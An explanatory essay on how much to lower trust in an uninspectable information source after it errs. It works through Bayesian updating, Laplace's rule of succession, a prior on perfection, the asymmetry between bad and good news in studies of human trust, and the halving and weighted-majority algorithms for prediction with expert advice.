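# Revising Trust in a System After It Fails: Total Distrust, Graded Updating and Unstable Reliability

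## What does it mean to trust a system, and what counts as a failure?

A source of information that has been right for a long time will sometimes give a wrong answer. Philosophers, statisticians, engineers and psychologists have studied how much its users should lower their trust after such an error, and whether they should stop trusting it altogether. The source may be a person, a measuring instrument, a weather model or an AI system. Its users see its answers but seldom see how it arrived at them.

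Both too much trust and too little can do damage. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* reviews research on how people work with automated equipment. It describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. It also mentions paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. Engineers call it misuse when people rely on automation beyond what it can do, and disuse when people reject automation that would have helped them.

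Users cannot check everything a system tells them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes that listeners can rarely confirm a speaker's reliability or sincerity in an ordinary exchange. Instead, they follow something like a default rule of accepting what the speaker asserts unless there is a special reason to object. The entry is about conversation, but people treat thermometers and railway timetables in much the same way. A failure is an obvious candidate for a special reason, but the default rule does not specify how strong a reason it is or how many later answers it should affect.

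### Reliability, trust and reliance

Here, an oracle is any question-answering source whose workings the agent (the person or organisation asking) cannot inspect. Its reliability is the probability that its next answer of a given kind is correct. Trust is the agent's estimate of that probability, and reliance is acting on an answer without checking it.

The words "of a given kind" matter because a system's reliability can vary from one kind of output to another. A forecasting model may be excellent at predicting temperature and poor at predicting fog, so a single reliability figure for both would not accurately describe either.

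Other writers draw these distinctions differently. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define reliability as "continuity of correct service" and trust as "accepted dependence", so that "trust" covers both the attitude and the decision. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, find that psychologists use "trust" for a judgement of what a system can do, a willingness to rely on it, and the behaviour of relying on it. These do not always match. Some people report that they trust an AI system but do not use it. In one cross-cultural study, participants claimed to trust AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

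The estimate and the behaviour are worth keeping separate. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that other factors also affect. For example, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, add that trust comes in degrees, while the decision to hand over a task is all-or-nothing. Suppose an agent will act on a source without checking it only if it thinks the source is at least 90 per cent reliable. A fall in trust from 0.91 to 0.89 ends the reliance, but a much larger fall from 0.99 to 0.92 doesn't change what the agent does. Behaviour is therefore a poor measure of trust. It can even be a poor measure of reliance, because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, a person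 who agrees with an AI's advice may have reached the same answer independently.

Trust is calibrated when it matches reliability. If an oracle is right on nine questions in ten, the calibrated level of trust is 0.9. An agent with trust of 0.99 trusts the oracle too much, and one with trust of 0.6 trusts it too little. Lee and See call any such shortfall "distrust", which is much milder than refusing to believe the source at all. They also think trust should do more than match reliability on average. It should have resolution, so that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and it should follow changes in capability over time.

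Even a perfectly calibrated agent will encounter errors. If an agent's trust in an oracle is 0.9 and the oracle's reliability is also 0.9, one answer in ten will be wrong on average, and no single error shows that the agent misjudged the oracle.

Philosophers dispute whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Annette Baier holds that trust can be betrayed, whereas a broken alarm clock can only disappoint us. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen replies that climbers do trust their ropes, in the sense that they stop asking whether the rope will hold. Whichever view is right, the estimate of a system's reliability needs revising after a failure, and "trust" below means only that estimate.

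### An oracle with a perfect record

Suppose an agent has asked an oracle 200 yes-or-no questions about whether a river will flood a certain quay, checked every answer, and found all 200 correct. The oracle's track record consists of the checked answers and whether each was correct.

The oracle's 200 correct answers in a row all but rule out guesswork, since a tossed coin would match them all about once in 10<sup>60</sup> attempts. But an oracle that will eventually err could also produce this record. If errors are independent, an oracle that is 99 per cent reliable has a 13 per cent chance of answering 200 questions without a mistake.

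Then something goes wrong. People use the word "failure" for at least four different events at this point, and the events carry different information.

In the simplest case, the agent checks an answer and finds it false. The oracle predicted that the river would flood the quay on Friday, and the quay stayed dry. Avizienis and colleagues define a service failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. They allow that the specification may be the problem, because a system can meet its description when the description does not capture what the users needed. If the forecasts concerned the lower quay and the agent inspected the upper one, the answer was wrong only on the agent's reading of the question. Avizienis and colleagues also distinguish a failure from the fault that causes it. A fault can lie dormant until something activates it, so a first failure after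 200 successes may come from a defect that was there from the beginning.

The agent can also discover that an oracle has failed without checking the river. Suppose the agent asks whether the quay will flood on Friday, then whether it will stay dry all Friday, and the oracle answers yes both times. The answers contradict each other, so at least one is false, but logic alone doesn't show which.

A conflict with the agent's own belief is weaker evidence of failure than a pair of incompatible answers. Suppose the oracle says that the quay flooded last Friday, but the agent remembers walking along it in dry shoes. The agent has a special reason to object, like the driver in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who asks a stranger the way to a petrol station and has heard that it closed earlier in the year. But the memory may be of the wrong Friday. Although both cases are contradictions, the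 incompatible answers are already a failure, whereas a clash with a belief becomes one only if a check shows that the agent was right. An agent who counts every disagreement as an error will end up losing trust in any oracle that knows more than the agent does.

The remaining event is a run of worse results, in which the oracle gets four of the next twenty questions wrong after its 200 correct answers. Any one of these errors could be bad luck, but all four are hard to attribute to chance, because an oracle with a steady reliability of 99 per cent would do that badly less than once in 20,000 runs of twenty questions. Avizienis and colleagues use a separate term, dependability failure, for service failures that are too frequent or too severe over a period. By their definitions, a system can give an incorrect answer and still be dependable, as long as its failures stay within what its users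 can accept.

### Bayes' rule

Probability theory has a standard method for revising an estimate when evidence comes in. The agent begins with a prior, the probability it gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is the probability the agent gives to the hypothesis after taking the evidence into account.

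Bayes' rule connects them. The probability that a hypothesis H is true and that evidence E also turns up can be written in two ways, as P(E | H) × P(H) or as P(H | E) × P(E), where the upright bar means "given". Setting the two equal and dividing by P(E) gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The posterior, on the left-hand side, equals the likelihood times the prior, divided by the probability of the evidence. That probability is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses the agent considers.

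Suppose a source with no track record is either good, meaning it is right 95 per cent of the time, or useless, meaning it is right 50 per cent of the time. An agent's prior probability that the source is good is 0.9. The source's first answer turns out to be false. The probability that the source is good and errs is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the probability that it is useless and errs is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The posterior probability that the source is good is therefore 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.05), or about 0.47.

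Trust is the estimated probability that the next answer will be correct, averaged over the two possibilities. Before the error, it was 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905. After one wrong answer, it is about 0.71, which is much lower but still well above the 0.5 expected from a coin flip.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds that the source is good are 9 to 1. A wrong answer is ten times likelier from a useless source than from a good one, so it divides the odds by ten, to 9 to 10. A correct answer multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9. If the source had given ten correct answers before its mistake, the odds would have risen to roughly 5,500 to 1, and the mistake would have reduced them to about 550 to 1, leaving the agent more than 99 per cent sure that the source was good.

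That reassuring figure depends on which hypotheses the agent considered. The agent in the example considered only a source that is permanently good and one that is permanently useless. It gave no probability to a source that was good until it broke yesterday, or to one that answers truthfully until lying benefits it. Bayes' rule cannot raise a hypothesis from zero probability, so much of the argument about trust after a failure is about which explanations to include and how much prior probability to give each.

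### Total distrust and graded updating

After the oracle's failure, the agent might adopt total distrust, giving no weight to anything the oracle answers from then on. The old maxim that one should never again trust what has deceived one before recommends a policy of this kind. On a yes-or-no question, the agent treats the oracle's answer like a coin flip, so its beliefs about the river are the same after the answer as before. Total distrust differs from believing the opposite of each answer, because an oracle known to be always wrong would be as informative as one known to be always right.

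Graded updating lowers trust by an amount that depends on the track record, the kind of failure and its likely causes. The fall from 0.905 to 0.71 was an example. Enough bad evidence can bring a graded updater very close to total distrust, but unlike total distrust, graded updating lets later evidence restore trust.

Everett and colleagues report that people quickly lose trust in an AI system once they see it make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to abandon an algorithm in favour of a human judge who performs worse. Whether such a rapid loss of trust is a mistake depends mainly on four considerations.

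How much an agent should revise its trust after a failure depends partly on whether it should have expected the failure. An agent with trust at 0.95 has already allowed for one wrong answer in twenty, so it has little to revise when one comes. It has more to revise when the wrong answer is to a question that no working oracle would miss.

The source may also have changed. Nguyen observes that climbers deciding about an old rope ask whether it still deserves trust after its own history of use and abuse, not what its manufacturer intended. Like the rope's early climbs, the 200 correct answers are evidence about the present oracle only if nothing important has happened to it since, and an operator may have replaced the software last night.

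A source's motives affect which of its answers are likely to be false. Lee and See list three bases for trust in automation: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. Under purpose, they include whether the trusted party has a motive to lie. A strategic source, which is truthful only when that serves its ends, might give 200 correct answers so that the agent will believe the next one, whereas a miscalibrated gauge's errors are not chosen to serve anyone's ends. Castelfranchi and Falcone object to reducing trust to a probability partly because doubt about a source's competence and doubt about its willingness call for different precautions. An agent deciding whether to act still needs a probability, but their objection shows that two agents can assign the same probability for different reasons, and that the same failure may rightly change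 their estimates by different amounts.

An agent's alternatives affect whether it should rely on a source more than whether it should trust it. A trail-running manual that Nguyen quotes warns runners not to trust wooden bridges and stiles, but then tells them to cross by slowing down for a few strides and finding something to hold on to. Often there is nowhere else to step. An agent with a second oracle, or an easy way of checking the first, can reasonably give up a source on modest suspicion. If the only substitute is the agent's own guess about the river, an oracle that is right 71 per cent of the time may still be the best source available.

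## How much should one error lower trust if the system has not changed?

The simplest case is an oracle whose reliability never changes. The agent does not know how reliable the oracle is, but assumes that its reliability is constant and that its errors are independent, meaning that for any given reliability, a mistake on one question does not make a mistake on the next more likely. Under these assumptions, one error after 200 correct answers should hardly affect the agent's trust in the next answer, though it may end a belief that the oracle never errs.

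### The rule of succession

The earlier example of Bayes' rule allowed a source only two possible reliabilities, 95 and 50 per cent. Suppose instead that the reliability r can be any number from 0 to 1, and that the agent starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value as equally likely.

If the reliability is r, the probability of n correct answers in a row is r<sup>n</sup>. The agent doesn't know r, so it averages r<sup>n</sup> over all the values from 0 to 1, and the average (the integral of r<sup>n</sup>) is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the probability of n + 1 correct answers in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next answer will be correct, given that the first n were:

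P(next correct | n correct) = [1/(n + 2)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century. For the oracle with 200 correct answers, the rule gives 201/202, or 99.5 per cent.

Errors need one more step. Any particular sequence of s correct and f wrong answers has probability r<sup>s</sup>(1 − r)<sup>f</sup>, and the average of this over all values of r is s! f!/(s + f + 1)!, where s! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to s. The agent again divides the average for a sequence with one more correct answer by the average for the sequence it has seen. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

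P(next correct | s correct, f wrong) = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

With 200 correct answers and one error, this is 201/203, or 99.0 per cent. The error has lowered the agent's trust by half a percentage point.

The agent's belief about r is a curve showing how plausible each value of r is. If the agent starts with a uniform prior, the curve is always a Beta distribution. The height of Beta(a, b) is proportional to r<sup>a−1</sup>(1 − r)<sup>b−1</sup>, and its mean is a/(a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). A correct answer multiplies the curve by r, which adds one to a, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 1 − r, which adds one to b. The curve is therefore Beta(201, 1) after the oracle's 200 correct answers and Beta(201, 2) after the error. This is called the Beta-Bernoulli model because statisticians call an event with two possible outcomes a Bernoulli trial.

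Laplace illustrated the rule of succession with the sunrise. Taking recorded history to be 1,826,213 days long, he put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. Generations of critics mocked him for this, but Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that Laplace immediately added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. The rule is a reasonable starting point for an oracle whose workings nobody can inspect, but a poor guide to the sun, because it is based only on past outcomes.

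### The hypothesis that the oracle never errs

A uniform prior gives zero probability to any single value of r, including r = 1, so an agent who starts from it can never come to believe that the oracle is perfect, however long the record. After 200 correct answers, the agent gives only a 50 per cent chance that the next 200 will all be correct. The statistician Harold Jeffreys complained that the low confidence given by Laplace's rule "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

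*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) reconstructs a remedy that the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the oracle being perfect and spreads the other half uniformly over the remaining values of its reliability r. A perfect oracle would answer 200 questions correctly with probability 1, and a fallible one, averaged over its possible reliabilities, would do so with probability 1/201. By Bayes' rule, 200 correct answers therefore raise the probability that the oracle is perfect from 1/2 to 201/202.

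The next answer can be wrong only if the oracle is fallible, which now has probability 1/202, and then errs, which a fallible oracle does with probability 1/202. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore 1 in 40,804, or about 0.0025 per cent.

Then the oracle makes its mistake. A perfect oracle could not have done so, so the probability that the oracle is perfect drops to zero. Only the uniform half of the prior is left, and the agent now makes the same estimate as if it had used Laplace's rule from the start. It puts the chance of an error at 2/203, or about 1 per cent. That is about 400 times higher than before the mistake, but the agent still expects 99 per cent of the oracle's answers to be correct.

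A single error can therefore matter very little or a great deal, depending on how many answers someone plans to rely on. Trust in one answer, such as whether the quay will flood on Saturday, falls only from just under 100 per cent to 99. But for someone who planned to put the next thousand questions to the oracle without checking the answers, the expected number of errors rises from about 0.02 to about 10. The probability that the next 200 answers will all be correct falls from 99.8 to 25 per cent.

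A similar case in mathematics is the Goldbach conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Wagenmakers and colleagues observe that a single counterexample would disprove the conjecture, but that any other particular even number would still very probably be the sum of two primes.

How surprising the error looks depends heavily on P, the probability the agent initially gave to the system being perfect. After n correct answers, the estimated chance that the next one is wrong is (1 − P)/[(n + 2)(nP + 1)]. The table applies this formula to the oracle.

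| Prior probability that the oracle never errs | Estimated chance of an error after 200 correct answers | Estimated chance after one error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.99% | 2 times |
| 1% | 0.16% | 0.99% | 6 times |
| 50% | 0.0025% | 0.99% | 400 times |
| 90% | 0.00027% | 0.99% | 3,600 times |

The four agents disagree widely before the error but agree after it, so the 400-fold jump mostly reflects how optimistic the agent was beforehand. Costa (2025) objects in *From Hume to Jaynes* that the prior weight on perfection is arbitrary, because no data can dictate it. Background knowledge can still make some weights more sensible than others. A prior of one half might suit a device that looks up answers in a printed table, while even 1 per cent seems too high for an oracle that forecasts floods.

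A single failure can rule out the claim that a system never fails without justifying total distrust of it. Lee (2020), in *Resolving the induction problem*, offers a rival account of induction, on which it can give complete confidence in a general proposition. As Costa describes this approach, confidence that the sun will rise forever is 1 for as long as it has always risen, and 0 from the first morning it fails to rise. Costa replies that this is a rule for accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and that it does not measure how far anyone should believe them. Even if we accept Lee's approach, only confidence that there are no exceptions falls to zero. By the formula Costa quotes, the confidence curve for reliability after 200 successes and one failure is Beta(201, 1), which has a mean of 99.5 per cent.

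Bayes' rule cannot revise the agent's prior on perfection if P is exactly 1. Such an agent has given an error zero probability, so when one happens, applying the rule would mean dividing by zero, and the agent needs some other theory of how to change its mind. Evidence short of outright refutation leaves a probability of 1 unchanged. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to keep probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are true or false by logic alone. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Even an agent who began with only one chance in a billion that the oracle was fallible ends up, after the error, at the same 99.0 per cent as everyone in the table.

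### What sets the size of the drop

Suppose the agent's beliefs about the system's reliability follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, and let N = a + b be the total weight of its prior and its record. If its trust is t, one error lowers it by t/(N + 1), so a longer record means a smaller drop. Starting from a uniform prior, an error after 10 correct answers lowers trust from 91.7 to 84.6 per cent, while an error after 2,000 correct answers lowers it from 99.95 to 99.90 per cent. The estimated chance of an error roughly doubles in both cases, even though trust falls by only a twentieth of a percentage point in the second.

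A strong prior, like a long record, limits how much one error lowers trust. An agent whose prior is Beta(99, 1) begins roughly as if it had watched the oracle give 99 correct answers and one wrong one. After 200 correct answers its trust is 99.7 per cent, and the error lowers that to 99.3 per cent. A sceptic with a strong prior of Beta(50, 50) reaches only 83.3 per cent after 200 correct answers, and the error lowers that by less than 0.3 of a percentage point. By contrast, if an agent gives some weight to the possibility that the oracle is perfect, one error removes that belief entirely, however strong it was.

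*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared real users with the Beta model. The 240 participants worked with a simulated AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. As results came in, they moved their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the model prescribes. The model's steps would be half as large if N were about twice as large, so people behaved on average as though they had more evidence than they did. This average may mislead, however, because *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that if many reports do not change after feedback, a pooled figure mixes how often people update with how far they move when they do.

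The order of the results makes no difference in this model, because the probability of a sequence is r<sup>s</sup>(1 − r)<sup>f</sup> wherever the errors fall. Statisticians call such sequences exchangeable. Zabell works through the sequence right, wrong, right, right, which has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20 under a uniform prior. If the error comes last instead, the probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is also 1/20.

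Suppose one agent saw the oracle get its first question wrong and the next 200 right, while another saw it get 200 right and then one wrong. Both should have the same trust in it, 201/203. Most people would probably worry more in the second case, and experiments reviewed by Biswas and colleagues find that people often give the latest outcome extra weight. That can be a mistake, but it can also be a sign that they suspect the oracle has changed, a possibility this model excludes.

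### Should bad news count for more than good news?

People often say that trust is hard to build and easy to destroy. For an oracle with a fine record this is correct, and the reason is quite general. An agent with trust t expects the next answer to be correct with probability t, in which case its trust will rise a little. With probability 1 − t the answer will be wrong and its trust will fall. The expected rise and the expected fall must balance, because an agent who expected its trust to go down on average ought to lower it already. It follows that

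size of the fall / size of the rise = t/(1 − t).

After 200 correct answers and a uniform prior, trust is 201/202, so an error lowers it 201 times as much as another correct answer would raise it. If the prior instead gives a probability of one half to the system being perfect and spreads the rest uniformly, the ratio is about 40,000. The ratio is much smaller for less reliable systems. It is 1.5 when trust is 60 per cent and 1 when trust is 50 per cent, and below that a correct answer changes trust more than an error does. For example, an oracle that names the exact hour at which a river will peak may be very useful even if it is right only a quarter of the time, and each success should raise trust in it three times as much as a failure lowers it.

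None of this justifies an extra penalty for errors, since ordinary counting already produces the asymmetry. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a Beta model in which successes and failures can have different weights, and fitted it to data from 39 people supervising simulated threat-detecting drones. Most of them gave failures more weight than successes. In one of the paper's illustrations, a success has weight 20 and a failure weight 50. Someone with those weights who watches a 90 per cent reliable machine will eventually settle on trust of about 78 per cent, and more experience will not correct the error.

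Bad news can change trust more than good news does, but surveys suggest that this depends on what people already think of the industry or technology involved. In the best-known study, by Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, people read 45 pieces of good or bad news about the management of a nuclear power plant. On a scale from −7 to +7, the bad items changed trust by −4.73 on average and the good ones by +3.07, according to a reanalysis that Eiser and White (2006) describe in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. When Eiser and White attached a similar set of events to the pharmaceutical industry, which their participants viewed less negatively, the good news had the larger effect. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified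 food. Those with clear opinions read events as confirming what they already thought, and bad news had more effect than good news only among the undecided.

The pharmaceutical result conflicts with the ratio above, which implies that a better-regarded source should lose more trust from bad news. One possible explanation is that people who think well of an industry doubt the bad report itself. That doubt can be reasonable when the evidence is a statement in a questionnaire, but it is much less reasonable when they have watched the failure happen. These studies measure how much people say their trust would change, so they can't establish how much it should change.

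*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the oracle's case. Its 200 participants repeatedly used an AI system's stated confidence to judge whether its answer was correct, and learned the truth after each trial. Errors influenced baseline trust more when the system was overconfident, and successes influenced it more when the system was underconfident. Participants seem to have responded to how informative an outcome was, regardless of whether it was good or bad.

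### Assumptions that could fail

According to Zabell, most attacks on the rule of succession have two targets. One is the uniform prior, which represents ignorance as equal probabilities. The economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether every statement in Arabic has a probability of one half for people who know no Arabic. The choice of prior matters less after 200 results than it did at the start, although it still matters for the sceptic with the Beta(50, 50) prior.

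The comparison with drawing balls from an urn is also open to challenge, because it assumes that each question is a random draw from a pool with a fixed proportion that the oracle gets right. Suppose the agent asked all 200 questions during a dry summer. A device that always answered "no flood" would have got every one right, and its first error would come on the first night of heavy rain. Its record would then be almost useless for predicting how it would do on the next wet night, and 99 per cent would be far too high an estimate.

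Errors can also share a cause. If a blocked river gauge caused Friday's wrong answer, it will probably cause another on Saturday, and the agent should lower its trust in Saturday's answer by much more than half a point. Similarly, if the 200 successes all depended on the same spell of easy weather, they count as far fewer than 200 independent tests.

The calculations also assume that the agent's checks are never wrong. This matters most for an agent who thinks the oracle is nearly perfect. With a prior of one half on perfection, the chance of a real error after 200 correct answers was 1 in 40,804. If the agent misreads the quay once in a thousand visits, an apparent error is about 40 times more likely to be the agent's mistake than the oracle's, so the agent should check again before giving up its belief that the oracle is perfect.

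The last assumption is that reliability stays the same, which Guo and Yang list first among their model's limitations. If someone replaced the oracle's software after the 200th question, the agent has seen only one answer from the new version, and that answer was wrong.

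## Is it better to drop a source at its first error or to mark it down?

The Beta model applies to an oracle with steady reliability and independent errors. Computer scientists have compared ways of responding to errors without assuming either condition, in a problem called prediction with expert advice. An agent consults several sources and tries to make few mistakes of its own. If it knows that one source never errs, it can safely drop any source at its first error. If every source may err, it gets a better guarantee on its number of mistakes by marking sources down.

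Suppose 16 forecasters tell the agent every morning whether the river will flood the quay that day. The agent hears all of them, makes its own yes-or-no prediction, and learns the truth in the evening. An "expert" here is anyone with an opinion, "not necessarily someone who knows anything" (Blum and Sharma, 2025, *Online learning*). The lecture notes *Learning from Experts* allow the experts to collude and an adversary to choose the outcomes.

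Under such weak assumptions, no method can guarantee few mistakes. If the agent's predictions follow a fixed rule, an adversary can work out each one and make the opposite happen. Theorists therefore compare the agent's errors with those of the best source in hindsight, the one with the fewest errors over the whole period. Below, N is the number of sources and m is the number of errors the best one makes.

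### Dropping each source at its first error

Under the halving algorithm, the agent trusts each source fully until its first error and ignores it afterwards. It predicts whatever the majority of the remaining sources predict.

If one source is perfect, the agent makes at most log<sub>2</sub> N mistakes. To see why, consider a day on which the agent is wrong. It followed the majority of the list, so at least half of the list was wrong too, and the agent strikes those sources off. Each mistake therefore cuts the list at least in half. The list starts with N names and always contains the perfect source, so after M mistakes

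1 ≤ N/2<sup>M</sup>, which means M ≤ log<sub>2</sub> N.

With 16 forecasters, the list can shrink from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the agent makes at most four mistakes, however many predictions it makes. If it instead followed one forecaster with no errors so far until that one erred, then moved to the next, it could make 15 mistakes.

No fixed rule can guarantee fewer than four mistakes. An adversary can have eight forecasters say yes and eight say no, then make the agent's prediction false. The next day, it can split the eight who were right four against four and again make the agent wrong. If it keeps halving the group this way, after four days the agent will have made four mistakes, with one forecaster still never wrong.

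If the agent thinks some sources are more likely than others to be the perfect one, it can use a version described by Blum and Sharma, which weights each source's vote by its prior probability of being perfect. If the source that turns out to be perfect had prior probability p, the agent makes at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) mistakes. That limit is four if all 16 sources were equally likely, but one if the agent had given the perfect source a probability of one half.

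The halving algorithm breaks down when every source errs, because the list ends up empty. A simple repair is to put all the sources back on the list and start again. Zhou, in *CSCE 658*, a set of lecture slides, gives the resulting bound:

M ≤ m(log<sub>2</sub> N + 1) + log<sub>2</sub> N.

The agent can make up to log<sub>2</sub> N mistakes while the list shrinks to one source, and one more when that source errs and the list empties. By then, every source has erred at least once since the list was last full. The best source errs only m times, so the list can empty at most m times. After the last restart, at least one source stays on the list, so the agent can make at most log<sub>2</sub> N more mistakes. For 16 sources and a best source that errs 10 times, the bound is 10 × 5 + 4 = 54 mistakes.

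Blum and Sharma give a lower figure, (m + 1) log<sub>2</sub> N, which would be 44, because they leave out the mistake that empties the list each time. An adversary can force all 54 mistakes by splitting the remaining sources evenly every day and, when only one is left, making it err.

Blum and Sharma call restarting wasteful because the agent keeps forgetting what it has learned. After a restart, a forecaster that was wrong only once is treated the same as one that was wrong every day.

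### Marking sources down

Littlestone and Warmuth's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1992) proposes a more forgiving method. Each source starts with a weight of 1. The agent separately totals the weights of the sources that answer yes and those that answer no, then predicts the answer with the larger total. In the most common version, the agent halves the weight of every source that was wrong.

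The proof follows the total weight W, which starts at N. When the agent makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer. That part loses half its weight, so W falls by at least a quarter. On other days W can fall but never rises. After M mistakes, W is therefore at most N(3/4)<sup>M</sup>. The best source has erred m times, so its own weight is (1/2)<sup>m</sup>, and W cannot be smaller than that. Hence

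(1/2)<sup>m</sup> ≤ N(3/4)<sup>M</sup>,

and taking logarithms gives

M ≤ (m + log<sub>2</sub> N)/log<sub>2</sub>(4/3) ≈ 2.41(m + log<sub>2</sub> N).

For 16 sources, log<sub>2</sub> N is 4. If one source is perfect, the bound is 2.41 × 4, or 9.6, so the agent makes at most nine mistakes. If the best source makes 10 mistakes, the bound is 2.41 × (10 + 4), or 33.7, so the agent makes at most 33.

Forgiving errors can lead to extra mistakes when a perfect source exists, as a smaller pool shows. Three forecasters say that the quay will flood, a fourth says that it won't, and it stays dry. Under halving, the agent drops the three for good. Under weighted majority, the three still have a combined weight of 1.5 and can outvote the fourth once more. Their weight falls to 0.75 only after a second shared error. But if the fourth forecaster also errs now and then, weighted majority still gives the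 agent a useful comparison between all four, whereas halving would leave it with nobody.

### How heavy should the penalty be?

The two methods are members of one family. Littlestone and Warmuth let the agent multiply the weight of a mistaken source by any fixed factor β from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With β = 0 the method is the halving algorithm. For any larger β, the same proof gives

M ≤ [log<sub>2</sub> N + m log<sub>2</sub>(1/β)]/log<sub>2</sub>[2/(1 + β)].

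The table gives the most mistakes that an agent with 16 sources can make according to these bounds.

| What remains of a source's weight after an error | Best source never errs | Best source errs 10 times | Best source errs 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with restarts | 4 | 54 | 5,004 |
| One tenth | 4 | 43 | 3,856 |
| One half | 9 | 33 | 2,419 |
| Nine tenths | 54 | 74 | 2,108 |

Heavy penalties work well when the best source is nearly perfect, because the agent finds it quickly. Light penalties work well over a long run in which even the best source errs often. If no source is perfect, cutting a source to a tenth of its weight after an error gives a better guarantee than dropping it. If one is perfect, the two guarantees are the same in small pools, and dropping gives a slightly better one in larger pools. With 1,000 sources, one of them perfect, the agent makes at most nine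 mistakes by dropping sources and at most 11 by cutting their weights to a tenth.

A fixed rule cannot guarantee fewer than 2m mistakes, where m is the number the best source makes, however light the penalty. Suppose one forecaster always says yes and another always says no. An adversary can make the agent wrong every day, yet one of the two forecasters must be right at least half the time. This is a serious limitation when the sources are mediocre. If the best source is wrong on 20 per cent of days, halving weights guarantees only that the agent is wrong on at most about 48 per cent of days in the long run, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

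### Following the weights at random

*Learning from Experts* points out that the agent gives the same answer whether that answer has 50.1 per cent of the weight or all of it. An adversary can exploit this by arranging close votes. Littlestone and Warmuth also describe a randomised version, in which the agent picks one source each day with probability proportional to its weight and repeats that source's answer.

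If a fraction F of the weight is on the wrong answer, the agent errs with probability F, and halving the wrong weights multiplies the total by 1 − F/2. That factor is at most e<sup>−F/2</sup>. Multiplying the factors for all the days shows that the final weight is at most Ne<sup>−E/2</sup>, where E, the sum of the daily F's, is the expected number of mistakes. Since the best source still has a weight of (1/2)<sup>m</sup>,

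E ≤ 2(m ln 2 + ln N) ≈ 1.39m + 2 ln N.

For 16 sources, the bound is about 5.5 expected mistakes if one source is perfect and 19.4 if the best source errs 10 times, down from 9 and 33. The halving algorithm also improves, from four mistakes to an expected 2.8.

An agent that knows roughly how many errors the best source will make (m) can adjust the penalty accordingly. Blum and Sharma show that the expected number of mistakes is then at most m + 2√(m ln N), provided m is not too small. With 16 sources and 1,000 errors by the best, this bound is about 1,105, whereas no deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than 2,000. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best randomised guarantee is half the best deterministic one, apart from smaller terms. The randomised guarantees apply to averages, so an unlucky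 agent can do worse, and they hold only if the adversary cannot foresee the agent's random choice.

Computer scientists call this general approach multiplicative weights, and it also covers errors of different sizes. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a version called Hedge, in which the agent multiplies a source's weight by (1 − ε)<sup>c</sup>, where c measures how serious the error is and ε sets the severity of the penalty. A forecaster who misjudges the depth of a flood by two centimetres then loses much less weight than one who is wrong by a metre.

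### When dropping a source makes sense

Dropping sources at their first error suits an agent who knows that a perfect source is available. Suppose a harbour office has 16 copies of a tide table, and only one is free of misprints. A copy with a single wrong entry cannot be the clean one, so the agent can put it aside even if 99 per cent of its entries are right. The agent does so because there is a better copy in the pile, and has not learned that the rejected one is unreliable.

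Nobody could know that one of 16 flood forecasters is perfect. If sources are dropped at their first error, a forecaster who is right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will probably be dropped within 200 days. An agent that only suspects there is a perfect source doesn't have to choose between dropping sources and marking them down. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) describes a hybrid in which the agent drops sources until none is left, but keeps counting every source's errors, and then uses the counts to set the starting weights for weighted majority.

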